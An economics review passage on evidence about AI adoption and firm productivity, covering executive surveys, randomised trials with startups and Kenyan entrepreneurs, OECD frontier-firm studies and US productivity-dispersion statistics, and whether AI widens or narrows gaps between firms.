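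Baslandze and colleagues think the gap between the two methods probably arises because better products and faster work take time to bring in revenue. Economists saw something similar in the 1980s, when computers spread through offices but productivity statistics did not improve.

Other explanations are possible. Suppose AI saves the staff of a 100-person firm 1.8 percent of their time, or about 70 hours a week. If the firm sells no more and keeps everyone on, revenue per employee does not change. The saving raises revenue later only if the firm finds a profitable use for those hours. A competitive market could also pass the benefit to customers through lower prices, in which case it would never appear in revenue. And executives who approved the spending have a reason to think that it worked.

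For 2026, the executives predicted a gain of 3.0 percent when asked directly, and the gains implied by their revenue and employment forecasts roughly double, to more than 2 percent in finance and other high-skill services. Their forecasts deserve some trust because past participants in the main survey predicted their firms' sales and prices fairly accurately a year ahead. But estimating how much of next year's sales AI will cause is harder than predicting those sales, because an executive must guess what sales would have been without AI, and nobody can check that guess afterwards.

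The median firm in the sample had revenue of $46 million and expected to spend only $35,000 on AI in 2026, less than 0.1% of its revenue. Mean expected spending was $8.3 million because a few very large firms spend far more. Baslandze and colleagues found that little of the productivity gain came from extra capital per worker. Most came from a rise in revenue-based TFP, which may include higher prices as well as greater efficiency. Firms that invested to improve their products or reach more customers reported larger gains than firms that invested mainly to cut costs.

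### Official surveys and European data

The UK government's survey looks more encouraging at first. For *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade interviewed a representative sample of 3,503 businesses by telephone between January and April 2026. Of these, 32 percent used AI, twice the share a year earlier. According to Ingham, half of the adopters said AI had raised their productivity, though only modestly. Costs had fallen at 24 percent of adopters and risen at 9 percent, and 64 percent saw no immediate financial effect.

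Much of the apparent conflict with Yotzov and colleagues' survey, in which 89 percent of executives reported no effect, arises because that figure includes firms that don't use AI. Half of the 32 percent of UK businesses using AI amounts to 16 percent of all UK businesses, compared with the 11 percent of executives who reported some effect. The two surveys differ much more on how many firms use AI than on how many have noticed an effect on productivity. The rest of the difference could come from the wording, because a manager may feel that the office runs better even when sales per employee have not changed.

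The UK answers also show a kind of selection that none of the usual comparisons removes. Among non-adopters, 65 percent said that AI had no clear business case or proven return for them. If they are right, the firms that adopt AI are those it helps most, and their gains overstate what the remaining firms would get from adopting it. A subsidy that persuaded the remaining firms to adopt would then raise productivity by less than the adopters' gains suggest.

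Colajanni's *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a working paper published by the business association Eurochambres in October 2026, found that labour productivity was higher where AI adoption was higher. The link was strongest for image recognition and process automation, and among business functions it was most visible in marketing and sales. The regressions use fixed effects to remove lasting differences, such as Germany always being richer than Bulgaria, but they cannot show whether higher adoption or higher productivity came first. A few prosperous years may both raise productivity and give firms the money to buy AI.

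Yu and colleagues found a J-curve in the profit margins of S&P 500 firms, but not in their revenue per employee. This may mean that the firms gained by cutting costs other than staff. Selection could also have produced the pattern, or hidden a real gain in revenue.

### An experiment with startups

A randomised experiment can avoid the selection problem, because chance decides which firms get the treatment. *Mapping AI into Production* (Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, 2026) reports one with 515 fast-growing startups in a three-month founders' programme at the business school INSEAD. Every startup received the standard training. Half, the treated group, also learned how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, to encourage them to look for uses beyond email and chatbots.

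Treated startups found 44 percent more uses for AI than the other startups, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12 percent more tasks and were 18 percent more likely to win paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times that of the other startups. They wanted no more staff than the others and 39.5 percent less outside investment.

The revenue gains behind this average were very uneven, and were largest at the 90th percentile and above. Suppose that 90 of 100 untreated startups earn $10,000 each and the top ten earn $100,000 each. If the treatment raises the top ten to $271,000 and does nothing for the rest, average revenue is 1.9 times as high, although 90 percent of the firms gained nothing. Each half of the experiment had only about 26 startups in its top tenth, so a few unusual successes could have changed the average gain considerably. The other outcomes, such as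 the number of tasks completed, depend less on a few firms.

Startups in both groups of the experiment could use AI, but the treated ones knew more about where to use it. The experiment therefore tests one part of diffusion, in which firms learn from others that are ahead of them. In most models of copying, such learning narrows the gaps between firms. Here the firms that gained the most from it were at the top, and the gap between the best and the typical startup grew.

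It is unclear how far this applies to older companies. A startup has few routines to disturb, so its founder can quickly try a better way to organise work. Participants in a programme about AI were probably also keener than most managers to act on what they heard. An established firm given the same examples might find just as many uses but take much longer to persuade its departments to adopt them.

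### Why the results differ

The table puts the main estimates into log points. They measure different things, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Source | What counts as AI | What the estimate measures | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acharya and colleagues | An installed AI product | TFP relative to non-adopters, after adoption | 8.5 |
| Rice and Guerrini | Statements to investors | Extra growth in revenue per employee since late 2022 | 1.6 a year |
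| Baslandze and colleagues | Spending on AI | Gain in revenue per employee in 2025 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Any use | Expected gain in sales per employee over three years | 1.4 |
| Kim and colleagues | Examples of where to use AI | Revenue relative to other startups | 64 |

Much of the difference between the top row and the surveys could come from the kind of AI they cover. A firm that installed TensorFlow in 2018 was probably building its own system. The most common use executives reported in 2025 was generating text, with tools their rivals can also buy. Calvino and Fontanelli's finding that builders kept their productivity lead after adjusting for selection, while buyers did not, also fits this explanation. An effect of 8 points for builders and close to zero for most buyers would be consistent with both kinds of evidence.

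Most firms also use AI lightly. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. Even if AI doubled their speed during those hours, it would save them only about 1.5 hours a week. In the UK survey, 14 percent of businesses rated AI as highly or critically important to their operations. According to The Next Web (2026), 4 percent of UK firms that use AI say it has reduced their headcount, so most of the time it saves has not yet turned into lower staff costs.

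The length of time since adoption also matters, but not in the same way for every firm. McElheran and colleagues found that American plants, especially older ones, lost productivity soon after adopting AI. The listed firms in Acharya and colleagues' sample gained productivity within a year, with no dip. These firms all had patents, so they may have had the engineers to absorb a new tool, or other changes at the same time may have raised productivity quickly. Either explanation is more likely than a dip at the first site to adopt being hidden in a large company's annual accounts, because a gain at that site would be hidden too. Executives surveyed in late 2025 had mostly had generative AI for three years or less, and they had not yet used the more capable models that came out in 2026.

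Finally, a gain in one task often fails to improve the firm's results. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, an article by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, where some of the startup experiment's researchers work, compares a firm to a production line that runs only as fast as its slowest step. Suppose a software company writes ten features a week but can test only eight. If AI doubles the speed of writing, the company still releases eight. A study of its programmers would report a productivity gain of 100 percent, its finance director might report a few percent, and its revenue per employee would not change. If AI then raises testing capacity to 16 features a week, the company's output doubles. Firms that find the slow step could therefore gain far more than firms that give the same tools to whoever asks for them, and researchers cannot distinguish the two with a yes-or-no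 question about AI use.

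## Evidence on the spread of productivity across all firms

Measuring whether productivity has become more unequal across an industry requires data on all its firms. Estimates of what adopters gain are not enough, because weak firms close, new ones open, and a gain of a few log points is small next to existing gaps. The best-known study using such industry-wide data found a widening gap years before ChatGPT.

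### The best firms and the rest, 2001 to 2013

Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2019), in *The Best versus the Rest*, used company accounts from 24 OECD countries. They defined the global frontier as the most productive 5 percent of firms in each industry and year, which is about 80 companies in a typical industry. The table shows how fast average labour productivity grew in each group between 2001 and 2013.

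| | Frontier firms, log points a year | All other firms, log points a year | Widening over 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 2.8 | 0.6 | 26 |
| Services | 3.6 | 0.4 | 38 |

By 2013, frontier manufacturers produced more than three and a half times as much per worker as the rest, a gap of about 130 log points.

The firms at the frontier change every year, so these figures do not follow one set of firms. If firms' productivity had merely become more erratic, the top 5 percent in any year would look further ahead even though no firm kept its lead. Andrews and colleagues checked this by averaging each firm's productivity over three years, and the gap still widened. Firms at the frontier had also become more likely to stay there.

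The divergence was strongest in computing and data services, where serving one more customer costs almost nothing. The TFP gap there grew by as much as 60 to 90 log points, compared with about 30 in other services. Even among the most productive firms in data services, the top 2 percent pulled away from the next 3 percent by 2.2 percent a year in TFP.

Laggards also caught up more slowly. The share of the distance to the frontier that a firm closed each year fell by almost 30 percent between the late 1990s and the early 2010s, and most of the fall came before the 2008 financial crisis. In the earlier two-group calculation, the long-run gap equals the leaders' growth advantage divided by the catch-up rate, so a 30 percent fall in the catch-up rate makes the long-run gap 43 percent wider, even if the leaders improve no faster than before.

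Creative destruction also seems to have weakened among the least productive firms. Persistently unprofitable firms became more likely to survive, and young firms made up a smaller share of all firms. The productivity gap widened most in industries where governments had done least to open markets to competition. Industries with more divergence also had slower overall productivity growth, so gains at frontier firms did not make up for stagnation at the others.

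AI cannot have caused any of this, because the data end in 2014 and the first adopters among Acharya and colleagues' listed firms installed AI products in 2016. Older digital tools may have contributed, since the OECD study *Digitalisation and productivity* found that they helped already productive firms more than others. This is only weak evidence that AI will do the same, because many firms needed specialists to use the older tools, whereas anyone who can type can use a chatbot.

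### Markups and unrecorded investment

Because these accounts record revenue rather than physical output, the frontier firms' measured productivity gains may reflect only greater pricing power. Several economists have found that markups became more unequal across firms over the same period.

Andrews and colleagues tested whether rising markups explained the widening productivity gap by estimating each firm's markup from its accounts and subtracting it from the firm's measured TFP. The corrected gap widened by about as much as the uncorrected one. They also tracked markups at the firms that were on the frontier before the correction. Rising markups explained about a third of the divergence in services before the financial crisis, but this effect mostly reversed afterwards. They explained none of the divergence in manufacturing. This is fairly good evidence that pricing power was a minor cause,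 although the estimated markups depend on how accountants classify costs.

Unrecorded investment, the source of error behind the J-curve, is harder to rule out. The accounts do not record spending on brands, staff training and better organisation as investment, and frontier firms may have increased this spending faster than others did. In that case the gap between firms would still have widened, but laggards could not catch up just by copying a method. They would have to pay for the same years of investment.

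The US firms in the sample are mostly listed companies, and Andrews and colleagues dropped firms that averaged 20 employees or fewer. "The rest" are therefore mostly medium-sized and large companies, and the study cannot show what happened among the smallest firms.

### What the official statistics cover

In the US, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics publish the spread of productivity among factories in 86 manufacturing industries. The figures below, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project*, give the productivity gap between factories at the 75th and 25th percentiles, averaged over industries, with larger factories counting for more.

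| Gap between 75th and 25th percentiles, log points | 1987 | 2001 | 2011 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 75 | 86 | 89 | 94 |
| TFP | 46 | 47 | 48 | 49 |

The gaps between factories in output per hour have widened considerably, but the gaps in TFP have hardly changed. Output per hour also depends on how much equipment and how many bought-in parts a factory uses, so the gaps seem to have widened mainly because factories now differ more in the equipment and parts they use per hour of labour.

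Between 2001 and 2013, the American TFP gap stayed at 47 points while the frontier firms in Andrews and colleagues' data pulled away from the rest. Both findings can be true, because this measure of the gap, like the 90/10 ratio, misses a change confined to the top 5 percent. The Census Bureau also publishes the gap between the 99th and 90th percentiles, which is a better measure for detecting whether the frontier is pulling away.

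The Census Bureau's *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity (DiSP)* ends too early to show the effects of generative AI. Its factory data stop in 2021. Its retail data, added in 2025, come every five years and stop in 2017. The next retail figures would cover 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the last weeks of that year. The Kansas City Fed compared newer productivity data with AI use up to mid-2025, but those data give one figure per industry, so they can't show the spread within an industry.

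Later data might still not reveal an effect. Suppose a fifth of factories, picked at random, gained 8.5 log points from AI, as much as Acharya and colleagues' listed firms. By the between-group formula, the TFP gap in the table would widen by about 0.2 points, but it moves by about 1 point in a normal year. Even if the adopters had started 30 points ahead, the gap would widen by less than 2 points. The series vary even more when small factories count as much as large ones. Measured that way, the gap in output per hour fell from 100 points to 85 between 2018 and 2019. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns against reading much into such changes, because factories rotate in and out of the survey.

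A wider productivity spread could also be temporary. Cunningham, Foster and colleagues used these statistics to study the idea that a burst of innovation first widens the spread, as new firms enter and experiment, and then narrows it during a shakeout. If AI follows that path, a wider spread in 2025 would be weak evidence of what the spread will be in 2035.

### AI users across fifteen countries

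The OECD has more recent data on AI use than on the spread of productivity. Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026), in *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, gave researchers in 15 countries the same code to run on their own confidential firm surveys, so the results are more comparable than most. The surveys cover 2017 to 2023 and, according to Calvino and colleagues, do not yet fully capture generative AI.

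AI users were more productive than other firms, by margins ranging from 7.7 percent in France to 31 percent in Belgium. The lead was larger among large firms. But AI users also tended to have more skilled staff and to use cloud computing, business-management software and fast broadband already. After Calvino and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the lead was statistically significant in only two of ten countries.

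AI may still have had an effect in the other eight. An estimate can lose significance because it has become less precise, and the adjustment may also remove part of AI's real effect, for example if a firm trained its staff or moved to the cloud because it wanted to use AI. Still, the pattern fits firms that were ahead before they used AI. It suggests that a laggard would first need usable digital records and people who understand them before an AI system could help it much. In Denmark, a firm whose share of university-educated workers was one percentage point higher was about half a percentage point more likely to use AI.

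### The case for convergence

The best reason to expect narrower gaps comes from studies of individual workers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the call-centre study cited earlier, followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gave them an AI assistant at different times. Inexperienced agents gained the most, in both speed and quality. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

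A company's workers are fairly alike because the same managers hired them, so a study inside one company could miss differences between the workforces of different companies. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) avoids this problem with an online experiment in which 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 solved a business problem with or without AI. The more educated group outscored the less educated group by 0.548 standard deviations without AI and by 0.139 with it, about a quarter as much.

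A firm with mostly new workers should then gain most, but this narrows the gaps between firms only if the less productive firms are behind because their workers are less skilled. The following hypothetical example shows how much this condition matters. An experienced agent solves three problems an hour and a new one solves two. Four-fifths of the leading firm's agents are experienced, against a fifth of the lagging firm's, so the leader is 24 log points ahead. AI raises new agents' output by 34 percent, the gain for novices in an earlier version of the study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), and does not change experienced agents' output. In the last two rows, both firms have an equal mix of new and experienced agents, and the leader is 24 log points ahead because it is better organised.

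| Why the leader is ahead | Who uses AI | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More experienced staff | Both firms | 24 | 7 |
| More experienced staff | Leader only | 24 | 29 |
| Better organisation | Both firms, equally well | 24 | 24 |
| Better organisation | Both, but the laggard gets half the gain | 24 | 30 |

Productivity converges only in the first row. That case requires the firms to differ in their workers' skills and the laggard to adopt AI too, but surveys find that large and well-managed firms adopt AI more often. The last row is plausible if using AI well is a skill. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) argues that this skill is unevenly spread, so AI may raise average performance while widening the differences. The online experiment offers some support, because the more educated participants used the assistant somewhat more effectively, which helps explain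 why they kept some of their lead.

Even in the first row, the firms' productivity converges only in answering customers. If this work makes up a tenth of each firm's costs, as in the earlier call-centre example, the overall productivity gap between the firms narrows by less than 2 points.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan entrepreneurs

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested AI on running a business, which is a broader task than answering customers. The participants were 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, such as food stalls, poultry farms and clothes shops. The median owner was 26 years old and had been in business for a year.

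From May 2023 the researchers recruited owners through Facebook and surveyed them three times before the trial began. They then randomly assigned 322 owners to receive a WhatsApp adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, with instructions to take account of Kenyan conditions and answer each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other 318 received a standard business guide, so that both groups had similar reasons to report good news. In four more surveys over the next two months, the researchers asked about revenue and profit, which they combined into one index.

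On average, the AI adviser made no detectable difference, with an estimated gain of 0.05 standard deviations and a margin of error from a loss of 0.06 to a gain of 0.16. In an analysis announced in advance, the researchers also split the sample by owners' performance before the trial. Owners who had been below the median did nearly 10 percent worse than similar owners with the guide, while those above it did about 15 percent better. If both figures are right, the adviser widened the gap between the halves by about 25 log points in two months.

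The evidence that the adviser harmed the weaker half is stronger than the evidence that it helped the other half. After a correction for testing several hypotheses, the chance of seeing a loss this large if the adviser had no effect is about 2 percent, compared with 9 percent for the gain. The difference between the halves is also statistically significant. Good and bad years evening out cannot explain it, because that would have happened equally among the owners with the guide.

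The online appendix by Otis and colleagues has more direct evidence on the spread. The table shows the standard deviation among owners with the AI adviser divided by that among owners with the guide.

| Spread with AI relative to spread with the guide | Before the trial | During the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly profit | 1.03 | 1.22 |
| Monthly revenue | 1.07 | 1.32 |
| Weekly profit | 0.92 | 1.14 |
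| Weekly revenue | 1.01 | 1.08 |

All four measures varied more among businesses in the AI group. However, a few large businesses can greatly change a standard deviation, and revenue and profit are not measures of productivity.

The same AI tool helped the stronger half of owners and hurt the weaker half. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* finds that both halves asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. The paper's first version had concluded that weaker owners asked about harder problems, an explanation the published version drops. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, explains that weaker owners tended to pick generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which cost them money without bringing in enough customers. Stronger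 owners chose ideas that suited their business. One car-wash owner, for example, began selling cold sodas to people waiting for their cars.

It is uncertain how far this applies to firms in late 2026. GPT-4 is much weaker than today's models, and it had only the information the owner typed. An AI agent with access to the accounts might detect that a price cut would eliminate the profit margin. But if the problem is the owner's judgment, better advice will not remove it while the owner still decides which advice to follow.

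### Later trials and new firms

Few later trials group firms by their initial performance. In the INSEAD experiment, where startups learned how other firms used AI, the largest revenue gains were at the top of the revenue distribution. This result comes from comparing the highest-revenue treated startups with the highest-revenue untreated ones at the end of the experiment, so it does not establish that the startups that began ahead gained most.

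*Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with millions of users and products on an online retail platform that added generative AI to seven parts of its service. The effect on sales ranged from zero to 16.3 percent, depending on how much AI added to what the platform already did. By the same logic, firms with poorer existing practices should gain more, which would tend to narrow productivity gaps. But the experiments compare parts of one company that was able to build and test all seven uses, which firms with poorer practices may not be able to do.

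AI may also change the spread of productivity by changing which firms exist. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) compares small local areas before and after ChatGPT's release. Areas with more AI exposure gained about eight extra small firms per quarter, while fewer large firms opened there. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) finds that more people started businesses alone, without a matching rise in high-quality ventures.

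If ten such firms enter for every hundred old ones and start 30 log points below them on average, they add about three-quarters as much variance, in an industry with the usual American spread, as a 20-point AI gain for a random half of firms. A study limited to firms with more than 20 employees would miss almost all of this added variance.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would measure how a firm's gain from AI varies with its productivity before it had AI. Suppose AI raises a firm's productivity by a + bz log points, where z is how many log points the firm started above its industry's average. If every firm uses AI, the spread of productivity is multiplied by 1 + b, so it widens if b is positive and narrows if b is negative, whatever the value of a. In the online experiment on education, where AI cut the gap by three quarters, b was about −0.75. The Kenyan results imply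 a positive b. Nobody has a reliable estimate of b for an ordinary industry.

Survivorship bias can change the sign of b. Suppose ten weak firms adopt AI. Five gain 10 points, and the other five lose 10 and shut down. Ten strong firms also adopt it and gain 5 points each. The weak firms gained nothing on average, so the strong ones pulled 5 points further ahead. A researcher who looks only at survivors sees weak firms gaining 10 points and strong ones 5, and concludes that AI narrowed the gap. The test therefore has to include each closed firm's productivity in its final months and separate closures from takeovers. It also has to count new firms separately, because they had no productivity before AI.

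The test would also need better data on when each firm started using AI, how heavily it uses it and for what purpose. Purpose matters because AI that cuts costs should affect the spread differently from AI that speeds up research, but only 4 of the 44 firm-level studies that Castellacci reviewed recorded it. To deal with selection, researchers could offer AI at random to firms from the whole range of productivity, as in Kenya, and follow them for long enough to outlast any J-curve.

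Much of the data already exists in separate places. Approved researchers can use the confidential factory records behind the US productivity dispersion statistics, and the Census Bureau surveys businesses about their AI use. Chatterji and colleagues matched OpenAI's customer records only to the accounts of listed firms, and still had to drop 117 of 534 customers, 67 of them because the firm had started using ChatGPT Enterprise after its latest available accounts. Official statistics take even longer to appear. The 2021 factory figures came out in September 2024, and with the same delay the 2025 figures would appear in 2028.
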